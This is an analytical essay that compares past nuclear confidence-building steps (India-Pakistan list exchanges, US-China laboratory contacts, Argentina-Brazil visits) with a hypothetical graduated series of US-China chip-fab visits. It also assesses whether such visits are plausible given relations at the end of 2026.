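India and Pakistan began with a promise not to bomb each other's nuclear plants. Israel had destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, and Pakistan feared that India might do the same to its enrichment plant at Kahuta. The two leaders agreed to the idea in December 1985, and their governments signed the agreement on 31 December 1988. It came into force on 27 January 1991. *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) states that each country must tell the other about its installations every 1 January. The agreement requires them to include the latitude and longitude of each site.

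India and Pakistan first exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on 1 January 1992. The exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Diplomats handed over the lists at the same time in New Delhi and Islamabad, even though the two countries had fought each other in May 2025. The same day, they also swapped lists of prisoners, and India asked Pakistan to release 167 fishermen and civilians who had finished their sentences. The two countries had also kept to the date in 2000, after the Kargil war in Kashmir, and in 2023, after India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan.

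The exchange probably survives because it is automatic and takes little effort. Neither government has to call a summit or admit foreigners, and one that refused to send its list would cast doubt on the promise that protects its own plants. Each government also has some reason to list the plants the other already knows about, since the promise may not cover an unlisted plant. It has much less reason to list a plant it has kept secret.

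Neither government has explained why the lists never led to visits, but there are likely reasons. The agreement bans attacks on the plants and doesn't cover what they make, so the lists give locations but no quantities of uranium or plutonium. Argentina and Brazil were willing to declare their quantities, but India and Pakistan were both making material for weapons, and both tested weapons in May 1998. Full accounts would have shown each country roughly how many bombs the other could build.

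India and Pakistan also disagreed about who should be part of any arrangement. Pakistan proposed mutual inspection in 1979, as Congressman Findley had to Argentina and Brazil two years before. India refused such proposals, partly because they would have restricted its own programme but not China's arsenal. Pakistan probably gave up little by making its offer, as Argentina had with its offers in 1977. India and Pakistan also have not settled their dispute over Kashmir, whereas Argentina and Brazil had settled theirs over the Itaipu dam.

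India and Pakistan also agreed in 2005 to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles, and in 2007 to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. These agreements are useful in a crisis, but each government still tells the other only what it has decided to disclose. After more than three decades, neither has the right to inspect any plant on the other's list of nuclear facilities.

### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

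The United States and China went further than exchanging lists, and they did so without a treaty. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to start scientific contacts with China on arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, then exchanged letters with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre near Beijing, also took part.

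*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), by Sandia's manager for China, describes a programme that was formally unofficial. No government officials joined the exchanges, but a committee of six American agencies supervised them, and Chinese officials approved their own side's work. Each country paid its own costs. The scientists began with workshops to find subjects that both sides could discuss. In August 1997, 18 Chinese scientists travelled for 28 hours from Mianyang, in Sichuan, to a workshop in Beijing on controlling exports of nuclear technology. The American embassy considered the workshop valuable because it was the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

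The largest project was a joint demonstration of how to guard and account for nuclear material. Work began in 1996, and the demonstration opened in July 1998 at the civilian institute, in a vault-like room that held real nuclear material. The United States provided most of the equipment, while China provided the building, the fence, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it. *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (Busch, 2002) lists what the scientists installed. Motion detectors, card readers and hand-shape scanners controlled who got in, and radiation detectors at the door could catch anyone carrying material out. The room also had cameras, a bar-code inventory, tamper-resistant seals and gamma spectrometers, which identify nuclear material by its radiation.

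ABACC's inspectors use some of the same equipment, but the room's purpose was to show how a country can stop thieves and dishonest employees from taking its nuclear material. It did not let the Americans check how much material China had, and China, as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, had no duty to tell them. A senior manager at the Chinese weapons academy told the Americans in May 1998 that his institute had to limit its work on nuclear materials to protecting China's own. Busch, who wanted to revive the programme, thought China itself might not have an exact inventory.

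The Chinese side also turned down some ideas. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of the seismic waves from mining explosions, which would help scientists tell such explosions apart from nuclear tests. The weapons academy said the work was outside its field. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared that the data might reveal how large those tests had been, and by June 1998 it still had no official permission to work with the Americans. Similar seismic methods had helped the superpowers settle their argument, but China had tested far fewer weapons and was more protective of what it knew about them.

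Both sides were still planning further work in the summer of 1998. They were discussing how to install the new equipment at a working nuclear site, and a project to track shipments of nuclear material was due to start in November. *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises* (Filarowski 1998) was prepared for a seminar in Shanghai that autumn on practising on-site inspections together. The exercises would have rehearsed inspections under the new treaty banning all nuclear tests, which both countries had signed but had not come into force.

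All of this ended after a scandal in 1999, when a committee of the House of Representatives led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing secrets from the American weapons laboratories. China denied it, and some American specialists doubted the findings. According to Busch, investigators cleared the exchange programme of any part in the alleged spying, but the visits stopped anyway. They did not resume after the FBI's espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a former Los Alamos physicist, collapsed in 2000.

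The scandal may not have been the only cause. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, and China suspended official arms control talks with Washington. But the accusations were especially damaging to this programme because they concerned the same laboratories. Any American official who approved another visit would have risked blame if a secret later leaked, and cancelling one would not have put anyone's job at risk. No treaty required the scientists to meet, and no unfinished negotiation depended on their results.

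Contacts resumed on the civilian side. In 2005 the two countries held another demonstration, costing 6 million dollars, at the same institute near Beijing, according to Terra Daily's *US Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, told reporters that it was, to the best of his knowledge, the first of its kind in China. He may have meant the first on that scale, since the institute had already hosted a demonstration in 1998. In 2016 China opened a centre for nuclear security in Beijing, where Chinese and American physicists worked together on ways to catch smugglers. The exchange between the weapons laboratories did not resume with it. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang had still been urging the two governments to restart that exchange, beginning with "less sensitive activities", as Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered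 by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports.

### What hostility changed

Enemies can evidently measure each other's secret activities before they have settled their main disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing over the Krasnoyarsk radar when their scientists lowered cables into each other's test sites. It helped that they wanted only to measure how powerful each bomb was, and that the cables revealed very little about how it worked. Argentina and Brazil needed far wider access to check all their nuclear material.

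Goodwill counted for less between enemies. Sarney was not very worried when he toured Pilcaniyeu, but the Reagan administration already believed that Krasnoyarsk was a violation, so it saw a friendly tour for opposition congressmen as propaganda. Its suspicions were correct. A host can give visitors generous access and still hide something if they are looking at the wrong thing.

Spying is also a bigger problem for the United States and China than it was for Argentina and Brazil, whose treaty protected the commercial secrets they worried about. American politicians feared that meetings between American and Chinese weapons scientists would help China build better warheads, and that fear ended the meetings, although nobody showed that they had leaked anything. Civilian cooperation on guarding nuclear material recovered within about six years, probably because it involved fewer secrets.

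A treaty would have made the exchanges harder to cancel, but it would not necessarily have led to further steps. India and Pakistan have kept a binding agreement through several crises without going beyond it. The Soviet-American experiment did lead to new rights, because both governments wanted to complete an unratified treaty and needed agreed measurements to do so. The American and Chinese scientists had a list of further projects, but their governments had not agreed on what those projects should achieve.

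## What would a graduated series of fab visits consist of?

Argentina and Brazil, like the American and Chinese weapons scientists of the 1990s, began without an agreed end goal. They reached a treaty by opening up a little more at each step. The table applies their steps to fabs. The series is hypothetical, and some steps would be much harder with chips than they were with uranium.

| Step | What it would reveal | What it would leave hidden | Who would have to consent |
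|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration and working group | What each government is willing to promise, and which officials answer for it | Everything inside the fabs | The two governments |
| Advance notice of technical breakthroughs | A new capability, shortly before the public hears of it | Breakthroughs the host keeps quiet, and how many chips it can make | The governments and the company concerned |
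| Reciprocal visit by senior officials to one named fab in each country | That the fab is running, and roughly how many scanners it has | Its output, and every other fab | The governments, the fab's owner, its customers and probably the scanner makers |
| Exchanges of engineers | What specialists could measure in a fab without learning its secrets | Production records, and sites outside the exchange | The governments, the engineers' employers, and the scanner makers if the work involves their machines |
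| Exchanged lists of lithography scanners | The most that each listed fab could produce | Scanners left off the list, and what the listed ones are making | The governments, every owner on the list, and the scanner makers if their sales records serve as a check |
| Shared register | Movements of scanners, and the declared output of wafers and chips | False entries and unregistered production | All of these, plus chip designers and the firms that package chips |
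| Inspection by right | Whether the declared figures match what inspectors find | Production at places nobody has declared | Both legislatures, and the owners, unless the law overrides them |

### Promises and advance notice

The two governments could promise openness, for example that neither will hide a fab able to make advanced AI chips. A promise of peaceful use like the one Alfonsín and Sarney made in 1985 would mean little for chips, because the same processor can manage hospital records or help plan an attack, and no treaty forbids either country to make it.

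The working group would have to settle which fabs the promise covers. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the world had fewer than two dozen plants for chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, few enough for officials to discuss by name. But if the promise covered only those plants, it would leave out older fabs, some of which have DUV scanners that could print finer patterns.

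Advance notice would follow the example of September 1987, when Sarney told Alfonsín about Brazil's centrifuges before announcing them. Sarney could do this because the centrifuges belonged to the navy. But most advanced fabs belong to companies with shareholders, and a company's lawyers might object to telling a foreign government something that investors did not yet know.

The notice could still prevent some alarm. In 2023 analysts took apart a new Huawei phone and found that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process. If China had given notice beforehand, Washington would have learned this in a calmer way, but it would not have learned how many such processors SMIC could make. China would also have been free not to give notice.

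### A tour of one fab

If American officials visited a SMIC fab in Shanghai and Chinese officials visited an Intel fab in Arizona, they would see less than the South American presidents did. Wafers travel between machines in sealed boxes, usually on tracks under the ceiling, and most guests watch through a window. From there they could count the scanners, which are large and easy to recognise, and get some idea of how busy the fab was that day.

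Even this would need the consent of several companies. Chip designers such as Nvidia, which own no fabs, would want to protect their designs on the production line during the tour. ASML services its scanners inside its customers' fabs and guards its own technology, so it would probably want a say too. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor as an export, so the tour of the Intel fab might need a licence. *Limitations of auditability in production processes*, from the Warsaw research centre CEZAMAT, asks who would let outsiders onto a production line to see closely guarded trade secrets.

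Argentine and Brazilian hosts could show a plant's capacity without showing how they made its equipment. Chipmakers would find it harder to show capacity without revealing part of their recipe. An experienced engineer who counted the scanners and the etching machines, which carve the printed patterns into the wafer, could estimate how many times the fab patterns each layer. Panels like those at Resende would not help, because visitors need to see the scanners to count them.

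A host could also stage what the visitors saw. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and replaced them with dummies carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. A scanner is much harder to fake than a server, but a host could hide one behind a partition. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works and to look for tampering with its labels. Visitors on a tour could do neither unless the host let them.

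### What a count of scanners proves

An example with invented figures makes the value of a visit easier to judge. The visitors count ten scanners, each of which exposes 160 wafers an hour and runs for 80 per cent of a 720-hour month. A finished wafer needs 20 exposures because the fab builds chips layer by layer.

wafers a month = scanners × wafers an hour × hours in use ÷ exposures per wafer

10 × 160 × (0.8 × 720) ÷ 20 = 46,080

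The fab can therefore finish about 46,000 wafers a month, and if its owner claimed 80,000, the visitors would know that the claim was false. But they have counted only the scanners. The other figures are estimates, which the owner could correct or leave uncorrected. Every row of the next table assumes that the visitors counted ten scanners.

| What is really happening | Wafers a month |
|---|---|
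| The example as given | 46,080 |
| The scanners run 95 per cent of the time | 54,720 |
| Each wafer needs 30 exposures | 30,720 |
| Each wafer needs 40 exposures | 23,040 |
| The host has a second, identical fab that is not on the list | 92,160 |

Counting the scanners by type would give a tighter limit. If only four of the ten can print the finest layers, and each advanced wafer needs ten exposures in total on those four, the fab can finish no more than about 36,900 advanced wafers a month.

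Estimating the number of working chips from the number of wafers also requires the yield, which is the share of chips that work. A single speck of dust can ruin a large AI chip. With 60 large chips on each of the 46,080 wafers, a yield of 30 per cent gives about 830,000 working chips a month, and a yield of 70 per cent gives about 1.9 million. Visitors cannot see the yield, and owners rarely publish it.

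The count would still be informative. Suppose American analysts think the fab is equally likely to have ten scanners or twenty, and that a host with twenty would have a one-in-ten chance of hiding half of them. If the visitors count ten, the probability that the fab has only ten rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

Suppose the analysts also see a 20 per cent chance that the host has a second fab it has never mentioned. The visitors would count ten scanners in the first fab whether or not the second one existed, so the estimate would stay at 20 per cent. Similarly, Alfonsín's tour of Aramar did not help Argentina judge what was at Cachimbo.

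### Engineers

Technicians from Argentina and Brazil visited each other's laboratories before the presidents toured any enrichment plant, so engineers might reasonably visit fabs before officials do. The engineers could also work together in a university clean room or on a retired production line, much as American and Chinese scientists built a model storeroom for nuclear material at a civilian institute in 1998. Visiting engineers could test seals that show whether anyone has moved a scanner, or counters that record each exposure but not the pattern.

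From this work, both governments would learn which measurements are possible, but not what either country's commercial fabs were producing. The engineers' employers would have to release them for the project. Since 2022, American rules have also required US citizens and residents to get a licence before they support advanced chip production in China, so the governments would have to make clear that the project did not provide such support.

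Exchanges inside working fabs would be harder to arrange. Argentina and Brazil had reached roughly the same level by different methods, which limited what either could gain by copying the other. In chipmaking, much of the skill is in raising the yield, and an engineer could learn useful techniques from a few weeks beside a better production line. Companies in the country with the stronger process would know that the other country stood to gain more from the exchange.

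### Lists of scanners

The two countries could exchange updated lists of scanners on a fixed date, as India and Pakistan do for their nuclear plants. The lists could give each machine's model, serial number and location, and anyone could then repeat the calculation above for every fab listed.

Scanners are easier to track than uranium in one respect, because third parties, the few companies that make advanced scanners, already know where many of them went. Suppose a country lists 290 scanners and the makers' records show that they shipped 300 there. On the invented figures above, the ten missing machines could expose another 46,000 wafers a month. The owner might have scrapped them, sold them or taken them apart for spares, but the other country would know to ask about them.

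This check would require ASML and its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, to open their sales records, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would probably have to approve. The companies would have reason to hesitate, since their records could become evidence against their customers. The check would also miss any scanners that China built itself.

The American list would have a different gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Most of its fabs are in Taiwan, so even a complete American list could omit the plants that make most of the AI chips American companies design. Aramar and Pilcaniyeu were each on their owner's territory, so the two presidents could open them, but Washington cannot open TSMC's fabs in Taiwan on its own authority.

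### A shared register, and why chips do not balance like uranium

A register would keep these lists up to date, as the common accounting system did for nuclear material. It could record when a scanner moves, how many wafers each fab starts and finishes, and eventually where each AI chip goes. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six track chips from production. Ansari rates a chip registry "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a registry of who owns AI chips and where they are would take less than a year.

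A chip registry would be incomplete at first. Epoch AI, the research group whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and linked 15.7 million of them to known owners. Argentina and Brazil also had to declare material from years of secret work, but their inspectors could weigh and sample it.

The material balance that exposes missing uranium would be the hardest part of nuclear safeguards for the register to replace. A fab can keep a similar account of its wafers, but a wafer's value depends on how many of its chips work, and only the owner's tests show that.

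Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers with 60 large chips on each, again with invented numbers. The owner reports a yield of 40 per cent when it is really 60 per cent, and records the difference as scrap. The wafer account still balances, but it omits 120,000 working chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. If the missing chips were as powerful as H100s, the owner could divide them among 24 sites of 5,000 each, all below that size.

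Inspectors could make this harder by testing a random sample of the scrap. They could also check how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory the fab's owner bought, since AI chips need them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. If each chip takes six stacks, the declared 240,000 chips need 1.44 million stacks, while the true 360,000 need 2.16 million. The memory makers' sales would show the difference, provided the companies shared their figures and the fab's owner had no other supplier. This resembles checking a fuel factory's scales against its customer's, but more companies would have to agree to it.

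Fab inspectors would also have no equivalent of the dust samples that nuclear inspectors take at enrichment plants, because a fab's dust wouldn't identify the chips it made last month. The nearest substitute would be to examine the chips themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests monitoring new chips through independent teardowns and with help from the few companies that make them, including SMIC and Intel, because these companies see much of each design. A teardown shows what a chip can do, but not how many copies exist.

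Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because a modern fab is a huge building full of imported machines and is harder to hide than a small centrifuge plant. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret fab for the most advanced AI chips today, and expect this to remain true for the next few years. It is more likely that a known fab, thought to make chips for cars, would secretly use some of its DUV scanners to make AI chips. The lists would therefore have to include many ordinary fabs, whose owners would also have to consent.

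### Inspection by right

An inspector could return to the same fab without an invitation, compare serial numbers with the list, and read the scanners' logs. A modern scanner records the wafers it exposes, so an untampered log would provide measurements to replace the assumptions about hours and exposures in the calculation above. Inspectors would need the scanner makers' help to tell whether anyone had altered a log.

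Scher and Thiergart's version of fab inspection also includes cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees. Inspectors would check that a plant has the capacity its owner claims and makes nothing unauthorised. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) would have them check that a fab stays under a ceiling on the number of chips, or that it makes only approved designs. Checking designs is harder. A fab prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and CEZAMAT points out that inspectors cannot easily be sure the masks they see are the ones the fab uses. Taking random wafers from the line and examining the finished chips would partly solve this but expose the customer's design.

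ABACC's cross-border inspections would be a poor fit for chips, because an engineer who inspected a competitor's fab would take valuable knowledge home. A fab's secrets might be safer with inspectors who work for neither government. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) recommend neutral verification bodies and ways for companies to share data without revealing all of it, and hope that these would work even between geopolitical competitors. They focus mainly on detecting whether someone has tampered with a chip, so their methods would need adapting to count output.

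Private owners would not need a veto over visits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors already visit private chemical plants in the United States, and American officials can seek a warrant if an owner refuses. Both countries' legislatures would have to pass similar laws for fabs. Consent would be harder to get from American companies, because the Chinese government has more ways to persuade a company such as SMIC, which has large state shareholders.

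### How feasible is this, and does anyone propose starting with visits?

Recent papers are fairly optimistic about fab inspection. Ansari puts physical inspection of fabs and data centres in the top category of a four-point scale, "currently deployable", because inspectors already do similar work elsewhere. He sees labour as the main limit. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inspecting fabs as high, with less than a year of preparation. They rate the feasibility of tracking chipmaking materials and equipment as medium, with one to three years of preparation. That estimate covers everything from raw materials to clean-room parts, so a list of scanners alone would be a much smaller job.

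These ratings mostly describe whether inspectors would know what to do inside a fab. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also found fab inspections in only three of the eight proposals they compared. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off in which a country may become less secure by being open enough to prove it is keeping an agreement. They call this the central political challenge for some agreements.

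In the measures that Koopmanschap and Barten compare and in Ansari's twenty mechanisms, people enter a building only to check something, never for a tour by invitation. Some proposals do start gradually. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by checking AI training runs only after they finish, and later extend the checks to earlier stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out stages leading to a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would restrict AI training and halt production at any fab that monitors could not track. The steps Argentina and Brazil took led to something far less demanding, since neither country had to stop enriching uranium.

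The idea of starting with visits therefore comes more from Pilcaniyeu and Aramar than from the papers on AI. Most of those papers begin with a rule and then describe how to check it. Alfonsín and Sarney toured each other's plants three years before their countries had any rule that an inspector could enforce, and a first fab visit would probably also come before any such rule.

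## Are reciprocal fab visits plausible between the United States and China now?

President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government appears to have proposed sending officials to tour the other's chip fabs. A visit to an advanced fab looks unlikely for now, although the two countries have already taken some of the steps that came before the presidential visits in South America.

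### Relations at the end of 2026

The leaders were on warm terms. Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport, a courtesy he had shown no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had adopted in May.

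Officials were also meeting more often. The two countries set up a Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November, and agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. They also extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Military working groups met in Washington and Shanghai in November to discuss crisis communication and dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. But a memorandum on preventing military accidents was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

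The two governments have kept the subjects that matter most for fabs out of the trade talks. According to *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the Board of Trade seems meant for "non-sensitive goods". That leaves out advanced chips, AI, export controls and Taiwan. Alfonsín and Sarney, by contrast, made nuclear policy part of a wider settlement.

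### What they have agreed about AI

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Each side published its own account, and no second round followed while President Joe Biden was in office.

Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government could check whether the other complied, but both included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting.

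The Trump administration restarted AI talks with China in 2026. Beijing confirmed a formal dialogue on AI after the May summit, and both governments were worried about terrorists and criminals misusing the technology, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The first session took place in New York in September, during a round of trade talks. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the dialogue. Both men also run the trade negotiations, so the AI talks may suffer if the truce breaks down, but the two could also trade concessions across subjects, which the diplomats in Geneva could not.

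Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. On 25 September the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms both from the Chinese side.

The channel is the closest match so far to a step that Argentina and Brazil took. Like their 1986 protocol on nuclear accidents, it commits each government to tell the other about its own mishaps but opens nothing to inspection. The protocol was more precise, though. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. A failure to report would also be harder to detect.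 A neighbour's instruments can pick up reactor fallout that drifts across the border, but an AI system that misbehaves inside a company may leave no trace abroad.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the November exchange, but by early December neither government appears to have announced that the delegations had met, or any result. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the next subject should be what developers have to do before they release a system. Both ideas concern AI models, and neither would involve fab visits.

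Bessent also claimed on CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would cover far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found it in no written statement from the talks, and the Chinese account says only that AI should stay under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Foz do Iguaçu declaration could not be verified either, but it was a signed text.

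### The dispute over scanners and chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for chipmaking equipment bound for advanced Chinese fabs, and it widened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The Netherlands blocks EUV sales to China. In September 2023 it also began requiring licences for the better DUV scanners, which print through a thin layer of water to get finer patterns, and a year later it extended the requirement to two older models.

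After the May summit, the United States kept its strict limits on advanced lithography and the best AI chips but eased trade in mid-range chips and equipment, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Chinese companies can buy the H200, one of Nvidia's second-tier AI chips, under licence. Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own.

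Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

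China has shown that it can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced that foreign products containing small amounts of its rare earths, metals used in the magnets and motors of chipmaking machines, would need licences. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on these minerals, but DigiChina describes them as suspended until November 2026. Suspended controls remain a threat because Beijing can bring them back if the truce lapses.

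The Dutch government is caught between the United States and China. In 2026 its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters that export controls were a Dutch decision. He opposed an American bill that would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, as El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports. If Washington ever wanted ASML's records to confirm a list of scanners, the Dutch government would probably ask for relief from this pressure in return.

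The dispute over export controls would make fab visits riskier for China than nuclear visits were for Argentina and Brazil. Those two countries were both subject to other countries' export controls, so neither had to worry that its guest would use a tour to tighten them. But an American official who counted the scanners at SMIC, which Washington has barred from buying much American technology since 2020, would learn how well the controls were working and which machines to block next. Beijing would be reckless to allow this without a promise that Washington would never use what the visitors saw to guide enforcement, and no president could easily bind Congress or a successor to such a promise.

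American officials already visit some Chinese companies. Under a 2004 understanding, they check that goods sold under export licences are where the buyer said they would be. China's commerce ministry arranges and attends the checks. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department warned that a company could lose access to American technology if its government delayed a check for 60 days. That December it cleared about 25 Chinese companies after the checks went ahead.

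These checks are partial evidence against the view that China will never let American officials in. They are very different from Alfonsín's tour of Aramar, because they are one-way, they cover particular goods, and China cooperates only because its companies would lose their supplies if it refused. The Chinese government would probably see a similar demand for access to SMIC as one more export control.

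### Would a Chinese EUV machine help or hurt?

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV scanner early that year, with help from former ASML engineers. The machine filled most of a factory floor and could produce EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Reuters's unnamed sources said the Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

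Making EUV light is only the first difficulty. In ASML's machines, a laser hits tens of thousands of drops of tin every second, and the hot tin gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors that are smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre. The scanner must also line up each layer of the chip with the one below, thousands of times a day. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines reached the public only in 2019. A Chinese team could go faster, because it knows the method works and has engineers who have done it before. In November 2026 Bessent still thought China's chip industry was "probably many years behind".

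Beijing might find it easier to discuss fabs once its own scanners worked, because it would no longer be accepting a permanent second place and would have less to hide. Rubens Ricupero, Sarney's adviser, similarly believed that Brazil could accept limits once its own enrichment had "tied the game" with Argentina. The prototype stage is probably the worst time to ask for a visit, since Brazil opened Aramar only after announcing its centrifuges.

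But Argentina lost no bargaining power when Brazil succeeded, because it had never been able to withhold centrifuges from Brazil. The United States can withhold scanners, as long as the Dutch cooperate. The value of that leverage depends on how soon China can do without imports. The table shows how much time a Chinese fab would gain from an American offer to let it buy EUV scanners, assuming it needed two years to get the imported machines into production.

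| When China could make chips with its own EUV scanners | Time gained if sales began in 2027 | Time gained if sales began in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | None | None |
| 2030 | 1 year | None |
| 2035 | 6 years | 4 years |

The figures somewhat understate the value of the offer, because ASML's machines would be faster and more reliable than China's first ones. Still, an American official who believes the Reuters dates should want to trade access to scanners for access to fabs soon, while one who agrees with Bessent has no reason to rush and may prefer to keep the lead.

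A working Chinese scanner would weaken the American bargaining position, but it would also give the United States a better reason to want visits to Chinese fabs. ASML's sales records would no longer show how many advanced scanners China had, so American analysts would need another way to count them.

Which effect is stronger depends on what Americans want from the talks. If they want to stay ahead, as the present administration does, a Chinese EUV machine is a reason to tighten controls on parts and spend more at home. If they want to limit AI development on both sides, it is a reason to seek an agreement, because the United States could no longer impose limits alone. I expect a Chinese breakthrough would make Beijing more willing and Washington more suspicious, at least for the first few years.

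### The conditions, one by one

The wider rapprochement between the United States and China is real, but they are far from settling their dispute over Taiwan. Argentina and Brazil reached a nuclear agreement only after they had settled a comparable dispute over the Itaipu dam. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Trump replied that he did not support Taiwanese independence, which avoids a crisis but leaves the dispute unresolved. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that Washington was not trying to strangle China, but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region.

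The United States and China fear each other much more than Argentina and Brazil did. The American and Chinese armed forces plan for a war over Taiwan, and both countries have nuclear weapons. In September CNN reported that the US military "almost started a war" because an intelligence report drafted with AI falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons (The Daily Upside's *AI Risks, Trade War Loom Over Trump-Xi Summit*). An episode like that is a good reason to have an incident channel but a much weaker reason to show the other side a fab, since the danger came from a false report and not from chip output.

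The two countries' chip industries are also far from equal. TSMC began producing 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, while SMIC was still pushing its DUV scanners to their limits to make chips at least a generation or two older. The evidence that parity helped Argentina and Brazil is weak, so this gap does not rule out visits. But it makes China less likely to agree to any freeze, and American companies less willing to let Chinese engineers near their production lines.

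The United States and China share some interests, such as keeping AI away from terrorists and avoiding an accidental war. But no powerful outsider is pressing them both, as foreign suppliers pressed Argentina and Brazil. China's foreign ministry repeated in September that it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

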